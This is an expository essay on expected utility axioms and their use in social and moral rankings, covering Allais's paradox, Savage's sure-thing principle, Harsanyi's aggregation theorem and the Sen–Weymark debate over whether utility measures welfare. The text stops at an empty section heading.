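# Whether the rationality axioms of expected utility theory apply to social and moral rankings

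## The rationality axioms and the rankings they might govern

Expected utility theory is the standard theory of rational choice when the results of a choice are uncertain. Its modern form dates from the 1940s, when the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out a few axioms, or conditions, on a person's preferences among gambles. They showed that anyone whose preferences meet these axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility, which is the sum of the numerical utilities of the possible results, each multiplied by the probability of that result. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage extended the theory to choices where the probabilities are not given. Both theories concern one person, and their axioms concern only how that person's preferences fit together. *Decision Theory* (2015), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls this "a minimal account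 of rationality" because it leaves aside what a person should want and what it would be reasonable to believe.

Governments and moral theories also have to rank risky options. A social ranking is an ordering of outcomes or prospects made on behalf of a whole group. A moral ranking is a moral theory's ordering of outcomes, prospects or acts from better to worse. For a long time, economists who studied such rankings left uncertainty out. As Mongin and Pivato point out in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, even Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem about combining individual rankings most naturally concerns alternatives whose nature everyone knows. But in the 1950s the economist John Harsanyi imposed von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms on a social ranking and, with one further principle, derived a ranking that adds up individual utilities. Whether it is legitimate to impose the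 axioms on social rankings is disputed, and the answer depends on what exactly they require.

### Four axioms for ranking lotteries

Suppose a health ministry must choose between two policies against an outbreak. There are three possible outcomes: a good one, G, where the disease disappears; a middling one, M, where it persists at a low level; and a bad one, B, where it spreads through the country. The ministry knows the probability of each outcome under each policy.

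| Policy | G | M | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Quarantine | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Each row is a lottery, a list of possible outcomes with a known probability for each. Let X, Y and Z stand for any lotteries. Write X ≽ Y for "X is at least as good as Y", X ≻ Y for "X is better than Y" and X ∼ Y for "X and Y are equally good". The expression pX + (1 − p)Y stands for a lottery that leads to X with probability p and otherwise to Y. The VNM axioms, as economists abbreviate the two names, are then these:

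- Completeness: for any X and Y, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X.
- Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- Continuity: if X ≻ Y and Y ≻ Z, there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y and Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z.
- Independence: if X ≻ Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z, for any Z and any p above 0.

Completeness requires the ministry to rank the vaccine above, below or equal to the quarantine, and to rank every other pair of lotteries in the same way. This is a stronger requirement than it seems when the outcomes differ in kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of teaching two more people to read versus enabling two more people to reach the age of sixty; it is questionable whether anyone must have a view about which is better. Transitivity applies when the ministry compares a third policy, such as a travel ban. If the vaccine is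 at least as good as the quarantine and the quarantine is at least as good as the ban, the vaccine must be at least as good as the ban.

Continuity excludes absolute priorities. A ministry that put avoiding any risk of B before everything else would violate the axiom, because it would rank M for certain above every gamble between G and B, even one with a one-in-a-billion chance of B. Some people find this attitude reasonable and say that no probability of winning ten dollars could justify a risk of death. The usual reply is that the same people would accept the small risk of death in crossing a road to pick up a ten-dollar note.

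To illustrate independence, suppose that whichever policy the ministry adopts, there is a one-half probability that a court will strike it down and the ministry will fall back on the same travel ban. If the vaccine was the better policy without this risk, it is still better with it, because the ban has the same probability in both lotteries.

Many people's choices violate the independence axiom. The French economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known case in 1953, and a version of it uses a hundred numbered tickets. The first choice is between $2,400 for certain and a lottery in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. In the second choice the 66 tickets pay nothing under either option, so one option has 34 tickets that pay $2,400 and the other has 33 that pay $2,500. Many people take the certain $2,400 in the first choice and the 33 tickets in the second. The two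 choices differ only in what the 66 tickets pay, and within each choice those tickets pay the same under both options, so independence implies that they should not affect which option people prefer. People who choose this way often have an intelligible reason, which is that a one per cent risk of ending with nothing matters more to them when the alternative is certain. This is why the case remains a problem for the theory.

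### From a ranking to a utility function

The VNM theorem connects the axioms with numbers. Take a finite set of outcomes and a ranking of all the lotteries over them, and treat a lottery whose prizes are themselves lotteries as equivalent to the simple lottery with the same overall chances. The ranking satisfies the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, assigning a number to each outcome, such that

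X ≽ Y if and only if EU(X) ≥ EU(Y),

where EU(X), the expected utility of X, is the sum over all outcomes of their probability in X multiplied by their utility. That number u is the VNM utility of an outcome.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, build the function by repeated substitution, and the method works for the ministry. Give G the number 1 and B the number 0. The axioms guarantee that there is exactly one probability m at which M is as good as a gamble yielding G with probability m and B otherwise. Let the ministry's ranking put m at 0.8. Then 0.8 is the utility of M. In the quarantine lottery, replace M with the gamble that is exactly as good:

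0.8(0.8G + 0.2B) + 0.2B = 0.64G + 0.36B.

The vaccine is 0.6G + 0.4B. Both policies now involve only the best and worst outcomes, so the quarantine ranks higher because its chance of the best outcome is 0.64, compared with 0.6 for the vaccine. The quarantine's expected utility is also 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0). If the ranking had put m at 0.7, the quarantine would have scored 0.56 and the vaccine would have ranked higher. The two policies tie at m = 0.75. The axioms do not determine whether the ministry should put m above or below that value.

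The choice of 0 and 1 for the endpoints was arbitrary. If we multiply every utility by 100 and add 50, B has 50, M has 130 and G has 150. The quarantine then scores 114 and the vaccine 110, so the order is unchanged. In general, if u represents the ranking in this way, so does au + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function of the outcomes does. Similarly, Celsius and Fahrenheit have different units and zeros, but the larger of two temperature gaps is larger on both scales. Squaring the original utilities changes the relative sizes of the gaps. G and B stay the same but M falls to 0.64, so the quarantine scores 0.512 against the vaccine's 0.6 and the order reverses.

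Two limits follow that matter once there is more than one person. First, because the unit and zero of each utility scale are arbitrary, the theorem gives no way to compare one person's utility with another's. Two people may rank every lottery identically even though one thinks the best outcome is wonderful and the other thinks it is only the least bad. Second, VNM utility need not measure welfare, meaning how well a person's life goes for that person. M has utility 0.8 because the ranking places it equal to an 80 per cent chance of G. That may reflect how good M is or caution about risking B, and the number does not separate the two. Mongin and Pivato observe that the theorem alone gives information about attitudes to risk but not about intensities of preference, though they say further axioms might add the latter.

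The axioms constrain the ranking, and a utility function is one way of representing that ranking with numbers. Other representations are possible. For example, cubing the expected utility of every lottery leaves the order of the lotteries unchanged, although the new numbers for lotteries are no longer averages of the numbers for their outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* distinguishes two starting points. One can take utility as basic, in which case "maximise expected utility" is an instruction about what to prefer, or one can take preferences as basic and derive utility from them. A moral theory that ranks policies by expected total welfare takes the first approach, starting from a quantity which it already treats as morally important, while the VNM theorem takes the second. So a theory may satisfy every axiom and still not rank policies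 by expected total welfare, since the quantity whose expectation it maximises may be some other function of people's welfare.

### Savage's acts and states

Lotteries come with their probabilities attached, as at roulette. A public policy is usually more like a bet on a horse. Economists call the first situation risk and the second uncertainty. For the second, Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, a revised edition of the 1954 book, starts from states of the world. A state is a description of the world that leaves no relevant aspect undescribed, an event is a set of states, and an act is an assignment of an outcome to every state. The ministry's choice might look like this:

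| Act | Virus stable | Slight mutation | Severe mutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | G | B | B |
| Quarantine | M | M | B |

If the three states had probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, these acts would become the two lotteries in the earlier table. Savage's axioms are conditions on a ranking of acts and contain no probabilities. The first, P1, is again completeness and transitivity. Savage was somewhat tempted to allow pairs of acts that a person cannot compare, but guessed that this would be unproductive.

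The second axiom, P2, is usually called the sure-thing principle and is the counterpart of independence. States in which two acts have the same outcome do not affect how the acts rank. For example, both policies end in B under a severe mutation. If foreign aid would turn that B into M whichever policy the ministry had chosen, the ministry's ranking of the two policies must not change. In symbols, let fEh be the act with the outcomes of f if event E occurs and those of h if it does not; then fEh ≽ gEh if and only if fEk ≽ gEk, for any acts f, g, h and k. Savage illustrates the principle with a businessman who would buy a property if the Republicans were going to win the next election, and also if the Democrats were, and who therefore buys without waiting for the result.

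A ranking can fail here if the ministry follows a familiar cautious rule and ranks policies by their worst possible outcome. Without aid, the worst outcome of both policies is B, so they tie. With aid, the worst outcome is M for the quarantine but still B for the vaccine, so the quarantine ranks higher, even though the change was the same for both policies.

The third axiom, P3, or state independence, requires that if one outcome is better than another, it is better in every event that the ranking does not treat as impossible. Savage considers a person who is about to go on a picnic and can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket. The bathing suit seems better, but not if the picnic is far from water. The axiom survives if the purchases are acts and the outcomes are a swim with friends or an afternoon holding a racket on a beach. In the same way, the outcomes for the ministry are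 people's health, not a stock of masks.

This remedy creates a difficulty because Savage's theorem requires a ranking of every possible assignment of outcomes to states, and some of these assignments become stranger as the outcomes are described more fully. If one outcome is "recovery after a severe mutation", the ranking must include an act that yields this outcome even in the state where the virus is stable. The sure-thing principle also applies only if the choice of act does not influence which state occurs. If mass vaccination made mutation more likely, the table above would be the wrong one, and the ministry would need states that describe how prone the virus is to mutate under each policy.

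Statewise dominance is closely related to state independence. In its plain form, an act that has the better outcome in every state is the better act. A stronger version has two parts. An act is at least as good as another if its outcome is at least as good in every event of some division of the states, and it is strictly better if its outcome is also better in at least one event that the ranking does not treat as impossible. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, prove that for any complete and transitive ranking this stronger version is equivalent to P3, and they stress that neither P2 nor P3 entails the other. The worst-outcome rule respects the plain form, since an act that does better in every state also does better in its worst one. It violates the stronger version, because improving an act's outcome anywhere but in the worst state does not make the act better under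 the rule. So a ranking can violate the sure-thing principle without ever placing an act below another that has a worse outcome in every state, and critics of independence in ethics often want such a ranking.

### Where the probabilities come from

Savage's theorem derives probabilities from a ranking of acts by treating the ranking as a record of bets. Suppose a man has two eggs, one brown and one white, and is offered a dollar if he correctly names one that is good. If he names the brown egg, he considers it more likely to be good than the white one. Savage accordingly defines one event as more probable than another, relative to a ranking, if the ranking places a bet that pays a prize if the first occurs above a bet that pays the same prize if the second occurs. This definition requires that the size of the prize not affect how the bets are ranked (axiom P4) and that at least one outcome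 be better than another (P5).

So far this gives an order of events from less to more probable, without numbers. The sixth axiom, P6, supplies the means of measuring. It requires in effect that one can divide the states as finely as one likes, for instance by adding to each the result of a long series of coin tosses. Ten tosses of a coin that the ministry regards as fair give 1,024 equally probable sequences. If the ministry would rather stake a prize on a stable virus than on any 614 of those sequences, but would rather stake it on 615 of them than on a stable virus, its probability for a stable virus lies between 0.5996 and 0.6006. More tosses narrow the interval. Savage proves that only one probability function fits all such comparisons. Every act then amounts to a lottery, the VNM theorem applies, and the ranking is one of expected utility, with a unique probability function and with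 a utility function that is again free in its unit and its zero. (Acts with infinitely many possible outcomes need a seventh axiom.)

The probabilities therefore belong to whoever has the ranking. Two people who both satisfy the axioms may have quite different probabilities, and a social ranking that satisfies the axioms has its own probability function, whether or not any citizen shares it. Savage offered the axioms as something like a logic, to "police my own decisions for consistency", and conceded that he could not really refute someone who preferred to follow taste instead.

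### Social welfare functions and the Pareto principle

A social welfare function assigns a number to each outcome, or to each prospect, with higher numbers for those that rank higher socially. The number is usually computed from how each person fares: W(x) = F(w₁(x), …, wₙ(x)), where wᵢ(x) is person i's welfare in outcome x. F may be the sum, which makes the ranking utilitarian, or the minimum, which makes it depend only on the welfare of the worst-off person. Like VNM utility, W represents a ranking, but the welfare numbers it is computed from are supposed to be meaningful in themselves, and F can meaningfully combine them only if one person's welfare is comparable with another's.

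Nearly every proposal for F satisfies some form of the Pareto principle, which requires the social ranking to respect unanimous preferences. Under uncertainty, the principle can take two forms. The ex ante Pareto principle concerns risky prospects, before the uncertainty is resolved. If everyone prefers one prospect to another, the social ranking must place it higher. The ex post Pareto principle applies the same condition to outcomes, after the uncertainty is resolved. Each form has an indifference version, which requires the social ranking to place two options equally if everyone is indifferent between them. Each also has a stricter version, which requires it to place one option above another if at least one person prefers the first and nobody prefers the second. Philosophers, including Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, often replace "preferred by a person" with "better for that person".

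A ranking can satisfy the ex post principle but violate the ex ante principle even when everyone agrees on the probabilities. Suppose that the ministry has one course of a medicine and two patients, Ada and Ben. If they split the course, each has a welfare of 4. If one of them gets the full course, that patient has 10 and the other has 0. Each patient cares only about his or her own welfare and ranks prospects by its expected value. A coin toss for the full course gives each of them an expected welfare of 5, so both prefer the toss to the certain 4. The ex ante principle therefore ranks the toss above the split. The ex post principle does not rank the two, because whichever way the coin lands, one patient does better than under the split and the other does worse. Now suppose that the ministry ranks prospects by the expected welfare of the worst-off patient, which is 4 under the split and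 0 under the toss. Its ranking satisfies all four VNM axioms and never places an outcome that is worse for everyone above the alternative, but it places the split above the toss even though both patients prefer the toss.

If the ministry ranked prospects by expected total welfare, it would agree with them. According to Mongin and Pivato, an ex ante and an ex post criterion can both hold under risk, but they conflict under uncertainty, where people may assign different probabilities.

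### Two questions about a social ranking

Whether a social ranking of risky prospects must satisfy the axioms is a separate question from whether a ranking of distributions among people must satisfy analogous ones. Writers sometimes conflate the two, perhaps because the mathematics is so similar. Replacing states with people in the sure-thing principle gives a condition often called separability, under which people whose welfare is the same in two distributions do not affect how those distributions rank.

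A ministry can accept the axioms for risk and reject separability. Suppose there is a third patient, Cleo, and the ministry must compare the welfare levels (9, 2, c) and (5, 5, c), where c is Cleo's level in both. If it ranks distributions by the welfare of the worst-off person, the two are equal when c is 1, because Cleo is then the worst off in both, but the second is better when c is 6. Separability fails because the ranking depends on Cleo's level, even though the choice does not affect Cleo. Yet if the ministry ranks risky prospects by the expected value of this minimum, its ranking of prospects satisfies all the VNM axioms.

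Conversely, a ranking can satisfy separability among people but violate independence. A ministry might rank distributions by total welfare, so that people unaffected by a choice do not influence the comparison, and rank risky policies by the lowest total each might produce. Any two policies would then tie if both carried the same small added chance of a catastrophe worse than anything either could otherwise cause, even if one was clearly better before.

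The two conditions also have different grounds. Someone who finds the sure-thing principle compelling because only one state of the world will be actual does not thereby have a reason to accept separability among people, since all the people in a distribution exist together and some may have complaints about how they fare compared with the others. The ex ante Pareto principle can link the two conditions, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and some philosophers argue directly from possible outcomes to people, but either way the link is an extra premise. Another theorem derives the adding up of welfare from separability among people without using probabilities.

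Neither set of conditions guarantees that a ranking is good. Reversing every comparison in the ministry's ranking, which has G at 1, M at 0.8 and B at 0, gives a ranking that also has a utility function, with G at −1, M at −0.8 and B at 0. The new ranking is still complete, transitive, continuous and independent, yet it places a nationwide epidemic at the top. It also respects statewise dominance, judged by its own order of outcomes. If the old ranking was indifferent whenever all the residents were, the new one is too, so it satisfies the indifference version of the ex ante Pareto principle. It fails only when a condition requires it to follow the residents' strict preferences, because every resident prefers G to B and it ranks B above G.

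## Harsanyi's theorem and what it assumes about society

A social ranking that satisfies the VNM axioms can take many forms, and so can one that respects unanimous preferences. A ranking that does both has far less freedom. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, argued that it must order lotteries by a weighted sum of the utilities of the people concerned. Economists call this result the aggregation theorem. It has three premises:

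- Each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the VNM axioms.
- The social ranking of the same lotteries also satisfies them.
- The social ranking satisfies the ex ante Pareto principle. The indifference version is enough for the basic result: if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, the social ranking places them equally.

Choose any VNM utility function Uᵢ for each of the n people and any VNM utility function W for the social ranking. The theorem guarantees that there are constants a₁, …, aₙ and b such that, for every lottery p,

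W(p) = a₁U₁(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p) + b,

where Uᵢ(p) is person i's expected utility from p. The constants a₁ to aₙ are the weights. The constant b only shifts the zero of the scale and never affects the order.

Harsanyi thought the premises "almost trivial" compared with those of his other argument for utilitarianism, which imagines an impartial observer with an equal chance of being anyone. Mongin and Pivato quote this remark and add that he used the premises controversially. Each premise assumes something substantial. People who choose as Allais described violate the premise about individuals, so the theorem does not cover their actual preferences. The philosopher John Broome avoided this difficulty by restating the theorem in terms of what is better for each person. His version requires the facts about what is better for a person to be as complete and consistent as the axioms demand.

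The Pareto premise makes the social ranking depend on individuals alone. Harsanyi intended this, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk quote his wish to exclude "the separate interests of a superindividual state". If every citizen were indifferent to whether a medieval chapel survived, the social ranking would have to rank its survival and its loss equally. Because the probabilities in each lottery are given, the theorem also assumes that people agree about how likely each outcome is, and it fails when they disagree.

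### Why the ranking must be a weighted sum

Each lottery p gives the two patients, Ada and Ben, expected utilities U₁(p) and U₂(p). If two lotteries have the same pair of expected utilities, Ada and Ben are each indifferent between them, so by Pareto indifference the social ranking must place the lotteries equally. The social value of a lottery therefore depends only on its pair, and we can write W(p) = F(U₁(p), U₂(p)) for some function F.

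The VNM axioms restrict F. If a fair coin decides between two lotteries, Ada's expected utility is the average of her expected utilities from the two, and the same holds for Ben, because their preferences satisfy the axioms. The social value of the toss is likewise the average of the two social values, because the social ranking satisfies them too. F must therefore turn the average of two utility pairs into the average of their social values. The same must hold for mixtures in any other proportion, so F must be a linear function plus a constant.

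Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show where the addition comes from. Set both patients' scales so that the worst outcome for each is 0, and let F(0, 0) be 0 as well. Now compare two coin tosses:

- Heads gives the patients (x, y) and tails gives them (0, 0).
- Heads gives them (x, 0) and tails gives them (0, y).

Ada has an even chance of x in both cases, and Ben has an even chance of y. Both are indifferent, so the tosses have the same social value:

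½F(x, y) + ½F(0, 0) = ½F(x, 0) + ½F(0, y).

Since F(0, 0) is 0, it follows that F(x, y) = F(x, 0) + F(0, y). The social value of a pair is the sum of two parts, one proportional to Ada's utility and the other to Ben's. For example, a lottery that yields (1, 0) with probability 0.3 and (0, 0) otherwise has the pair (0.3, 0), so F(0.3, 0) must be 0.3 times F(1, 0). Ada's weight is therefore F(1, 0), and Ben's is F(0, 1).

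Most of the moral content of the proof is in the comparison of the two tosses. In one toss either both patients benefit or neither does, and in the other exactly one benefits. Pareto indifference implies that this difference does not matter, because each patient has the same prospects in both tosses. Someone who dislikes unequal outcomes may think that it does matter.

This version of the proof assumes that outcomes such as (x, 0) are available, in other words that any fate for Ada can accompany any fate for Ben. Harsanyi relied on this assumption without stating it until 1992, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note. The theorem holds without it. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, give a proof that works from a table of utilities, whatever the entries. Suppose there are only four outcomes:

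| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Outcome 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada's utility | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Ben's utility | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

Let the social values of the first three outcomes be 5, 5 and 2. A weight of 1 for Ada and 2 for Ben reproduces these values, but some choice of weights and constant would reproduce any three values, so only the fourth outcome tests the weighted sum. A coin toss between outcomes 1 and 2 and a coin toss between outcomes 3 and 4 both give Ada an expected utility of 2 and Ben 1.5. Pareto indifference therefore requires the two tosses to have the same social value, so the value of outcome 4 must be 5 + 5 − 2 = 8. The weights of 1 and 2 also give 2 + 2 × 3 = 8.

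### A coin toss between (2, 0) and (0, 2)

Suppose the ranking must also treat the patients equally, so that swapping Ada's and Ben's utilities makes an outcome neither better nor worse. If the three possible outcomes have utilities (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1), then (2, 0) is exactly as good as (1, 1).

1. A fair coin toss between (2, 0) and (0, 2) is as good as (1, 1) for certain. Each patient's expected utility from the toss is ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1, so each is indifferent, and Pareto indifference carries this over to the social ranking.
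2. The outcome (2, 0) is as good as (0, 2), by equal treatment.
3. The toss is as good as (2, 0), by independence, since it is a mixture of two equally good outcomes.
4. So (2, 0) is as good as (1, 1), by transitivity.

Step 3 needs more argument, because independence as stated earlier applies to cases where one lottery is better than another. Let T be the coin toss, and suppose that T is better than (2, 0), and so also better than (0, 2). If T and (2, 0) are each mixed equally with (0, 2), independence implies that an even chance of T or (0, 2) is better than an even chance of (2, 0) or (0, 2), which is T itself. But if T and (0, 2) are each mixed equally with T, independence implies that T is better than an even chance of T or (0, 2), which contradicts the first result. The same reasoning shows that T cannot be worse than (2, 0), so by completeness they are equally good.

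Anyone who thinks (1, 1) is better than (2, 0) must reject one of the steps. A ministry that ranks lotteries by the expected utility of the worst-off patient rejects step 1, because it gives the toss a value of 0 and the certain (1, 1) a value of 1. The economist Peter Diamond rejected step 3 in 1967 because he thought tossing a coin was fairer than giving the benefit to one person outright.

Harsanyi's three premises do not require equal treatment. A ministry could give Ben twice Ada's weight and still satisfy all three. It would reject step 2, since it would value (2, 0) at 2 and (0, 2) at 4. It would value both the toss and (1, 1) at 3.

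### Signs, weights and comparisons between people

Under the indifference version of the Pareto principle, the weights can be positive, negative or zero. A ranking by Ada's utility minus Ben's satisfies all three premises, although it counts every benefit to Ben as a loss. A ranking that ignores Ben also satisfies them. The stricter version requires an option to rank higher if at least one person prefers it and nobody prefers the alternative. This rules out both rankings and guarantees that the social ranking can be represented with positive weights.

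Even then the weights may not be unique. If Ada and Ben have the same utility function U, and 2U represents the social ranking, then weights of 1 and 1 fit, but so do 2 and 0, or 3 and −1. The weights are unique only if nobody's utility function equals a constant plus a weighted sum of the others'.

A deeper problem is that the weights depend on the scales. Suppose the ministry's weights are 1 for Ada and 2 for Ben. If we double all of Ben's utilities, the same ranking has weights of 1 and 1. Ben's preferences have not changed, because the unit of a VNM utility scale is arbitrary. So "Ben counts twice as much as Ada" has no meaning until something outside the theorem determines how a unit for Ada compares with a unit for Ben. Weymark's *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (1991) therefore calls the rules that the theorem supports "weighted utilitarian". In 1955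 Harsanyi accepted that different observers would arrive at different weights. Later he chose the scales so that the weights came out equal, but Mongin and Pivato point out that no premise of the theorem justifies this.

Broome thought the theorem presupposes comparisons between people, whereas Richard Jeffrey thought it produces them. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think it does neither, because the quantities it adds are contributions to moral value, which are already on a common scale. Harsanyi himself thought that someone who accepts the premises must act as if comparing people's utilities, just as someone who satisfies Savage's axioms must act as if assigning probabilities.

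Suppose, however, that we can compare levels of welfare, and add a principle of impartiality: two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level. Let f and g be the functions that convert Ada's and Ben's welfare into utility, with the weights built in. Then for any two levels v and w,

f(w) + g(v) = f(v) + g(w),

so g(v) − f(v) is the same number at every level. Apart from a constant, which never affects the ranking, Ada and Ben must have the same utility function.

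It follows that Harsanyi's premises and impartiality cannot all hold in a society where people differ in how cautious they are about their own welfare. Suppose Ada is indifferent between a welfare of 5 for certain and an even chance of 10 or 0, while Ben, who is more cautious, is indifferent between the same gamble and a certain 3. No single function can represent both attitudes. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call it incredible that everyone would be equally cautious. Someone who follows Broome can reply that the relevant rankings concern what is better for a person, not what the person prefers. They can add that there may be one correct degree of caution, though this is a much more substantial claim than any Harsanyi stated.

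Peitler and Schlag choose the weights without comparing levels of welfare. They give each person's best option a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0, then add up the utilities with equal weights. Their derivation starts with a social ranking that satisfies the VNM axioms, the strict Pareto principle and anonymity, which requires the ranking to stay the same if people exchange preferences. They add two conditions from Arrow, that the ranking must ignore preferences over unavailable options and that removing an available option must not change how the others rank. No rule satisfies all five conditions, but slightly weakening either of Arrow's yields a unique rule, provided there are enough possible options. The rule uses each person's best and worst among all options possible in the setting if they weaken the first of Arrow's conditions, and among only the available options if they weaken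 the second.

Their example of price discrimination shows how much the ranking can depend on the weights. A monopolist charges students $20 and adults $35. If the law required a single price, the monopolist would charge everyone $30. Consumer surplus, the standard measure of what buyers gain, would fall from $10,000 to $2,500 for students and rise from $61,250 to $80,000 for adults. The total would rise, so the usual measure favours a single price. But if each group's surplus is measured as a share of what it would be if the good were free, it falls from 0.25 to about 0.06 for students and rises only from 0.25 to about 0.33 for adults. With equal numbers of students and adults, the rule that uses all possible prices therefore favours price discrimination. It favours a single price only if students make up less than about 29 per cent of buyers.

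The choice between the two rules also matters. Peitler and Schlag borrow a case in which one policy gives four children 1,001 toys each but lets a fifth child die, while another gives the four 1,000 toys each and saves the fifth. If these are the only options on the menu, the menu-based rule gives each child a 1 for the preferred policy and a 0 for the other, so the total favours letting the child die by four to one. The other rule avoids this result if the possible options include ones in which each of the other children dies, because the extra toy then counts for almost nothing. Its ranking therefore depends on which options count as possible. Both rules also treat the distance between best and worst as equally important for everyone, which is a strong moral assumption.

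### Whether VNM utility measures welfare

Utilitarianism is a view about total welfare, but the theorem is about a sum of VNM utilities. The economist Amartya Sen objected in the 1970s that Harsanyi had given no reason to treat the two as the same, and Weymark developed the objection in detail.

Suppose Ada's utilities for three outcomes are 0, 1 and 2. Cubing the expected utility of every lottery keeps the lotteries in the same order but gives the three outcomes the numbers 0, 1 and 8. The step from the middle outcome to the best is as large as the step from the worst to the middle on the original scale, but seven times as large on the cubed scale. Ada's preferences among lotteries do not determine which scale measures her welfare, if either does.

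If the cubed numbers measure welfare for both patients, the outcomes (2, 0) and (1, 1) in utility are (8, 0) and (1, 1) in welfare. The theorem and equal treatment still require them to rank equally, although the first contains four times as much welfare. The social ranking adds up the cube roots of people's welfare, so a gain counts for more when it goes to someone who is badly off. Philosophers call this view prioritarianism, and it is compatible with Harsanyi's premises even though it is one of utilitarianism's main rivals.

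Sen concluded that Harsanyi's result was "primarily a representation theorem", a remark quoted in Fleurbaey and Mongin's *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (2015). According to Hilary Greaves's *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Harsanyi replied that Sen was proposing to choose policies as a utilitarian would while refusing to use the name, and called this a "cumbersome camouflage operation". This reply does not answer Sen's objection, because a prioritarian who adds up cube roots of welfare disagrees with a utilitarian about which policies to choose.

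Even if the objection succeeds, the theorem still implies that the social ranking adds up one term for each person, whatever scale measures welfare. So if Cleo's welfare is the same under two policies, her level cannot affect how they rank. This rules out a ministry ranking outcomes by the welfare of the worst-off person, because its comparison of (9, 2, c) with (5, 5, c) would depend on c, Cleo's welfare. Mongin and Pivato say that this result would be a major insight into the structure of social welfare, but only if the utilities can be interpreted as welfare.

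### Replies to Sen and Weymark

One way to close the gap is to adopt what Broome calls Bernoulli's hypothesis, which holds that one prospect is at least as good for a person as another if and only if its expected welfare is at least as great. Welfare is then a VNM utility, which rules out the cubed scale. Broome conceded that the hypothesis looks implausible at first. It implies that exchanging any amount of welfare for an even chance of twice that amount or none is never bad for anyone.

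He responded by doubting that we have a measure of welfare before we consider risk. We may know that one life is better than another without knowing by how much, in which case we can use the hypothesis to define the amounts. For example, if an even chance of a banana or a coconut is exactly as good for someone as an apple, then the apple's goodness for that person is defined as halfway between the other two. Broome compares this to a pair of scales on which a banana and a coconut balance two apples, which would show that the apple's weight is halfway between the other two.

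Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, conceded that a proposal of this kind by Broome and Mathias Risse identifies a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he did not think it rescued Harsanyi's conclusion. The proposal relies on mixing lotteries as well as ranking them. An even mixture of two lotteries has the average of their numbers on the original scale, but not on the cubed scale. Yet the cubed scale can also represent mixing if we take the cube roots of the two numbers, average them and cube the result. Averaging the numbers directly is simpler, but simplicity alone does not show that the numbers on the original scale are amounts of welfare.

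Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe several other ways to measure welfare, each with its own assumptions. Health economists sometimes ask how many years in one state of health are as good as one year in another, which assumes that a person's welfare adds up over time. They also ask how many people in one condition it would take to balance one person in another, which assumes that welfare adds up across people, as Harsanyi wanted to prove. A more general method ranks changes, for instance by asking whether going from the first outcome to the second is a greater improvement than going from the second to the third. If one of these methods is right and gives different results from VNM utility, Sen's objection succeeds.

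Greaves argues that none of them was right, at least before the 1940s, because the word "welfare" was not precise enough. Suppose someone moving cubic boxes asks whether a box twice as big needs a door twice as wide. Everyone can tell which of two boxes is bigger, but "twice as big" could refer to side length, face area or volume, so the question has no answer until someone chooses. Similarly, nineteenth-century utilitarians could say which lives were better, but their use of "welfare" did not determine the relative sizes of the differences. On this view, Harsanyi was free to make the word more precise by tying it to VNM utility, which allowed him to prove a weighted form of utilitarianism.

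Greaves's reply depends on a tentative claim about what "welfare" meant. If the word already referred to some quantity whose differences do not match those of VNM utility, Harsanyi's premises would show that even weighted utilitarianism is false. If the word was indeterminate, other ways of making it precise were also permissible, and on some of them the same ranking of policies would count as prioritarian. If Greaves is right, Harsanyi did not change the subject, but his conclusion is a weaker objection to prioritarianism, because part of the dispute between prioritarians and utilitarians would be verbal.

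Fleurbaey and Mongin take Sen's demand literally and begin with an independent measure of welfare. They assume only that each person's welfare orders outcomes as that person does, not that it is a VNM utility. They then suppose that a classical utilitarian ranks riskless outcomes by total welfare, and that this ranking can be extended to lotteries while satisfying the VNM axioms and Pareto indifference. Given some technical conditions, including enough diversity in people's preferences, they prove that each person's welfare must be a VNM utility. Any other social ranking that satisfies Harsanyi's premises is then given by a weighted sum of welfare.

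A utilitarian ranks the welfare distributions (8, 0), (0, 8) and (4, 4) equally. If each patient's VNM utility is the cube root of their welfare, Harsanyi's theorem requires the extended ranking to use a weighted sum of cube roots. To rank (8, 0) and (0, 8) equally, it must give both patients the same weight. With a weight of 1 each, (8, 0) scores 2 and (4, 4) scores about 3.17, so (4, 4) ranks higher. In general, the same ranking can be based on both the sum of welfare and a weighted sum of VNM utilities only if each person's welfare and VNM utility scales differ at most in their unit and zero point.

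This reply is the most informative because it shows what a utilitarian has to give up. Someone who believes that total welfare is what matters and that people may reasonably be cautious with their own welfare cannot extend that view to risky policies without violating the VNM axioms or the ex ante Pareto principle. Fleurbaey and Mongin regard rejecting those conditions as the only serious way to escape their conclusion. They think Harsanyi could not have rejected them consistently, but other utilitarians are not committed to them. The proof also does not determine the weights, so it supports giving everyone's welfare some weight but does not show that the weights are equal.

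### When the ranking respects unanimity only approximately

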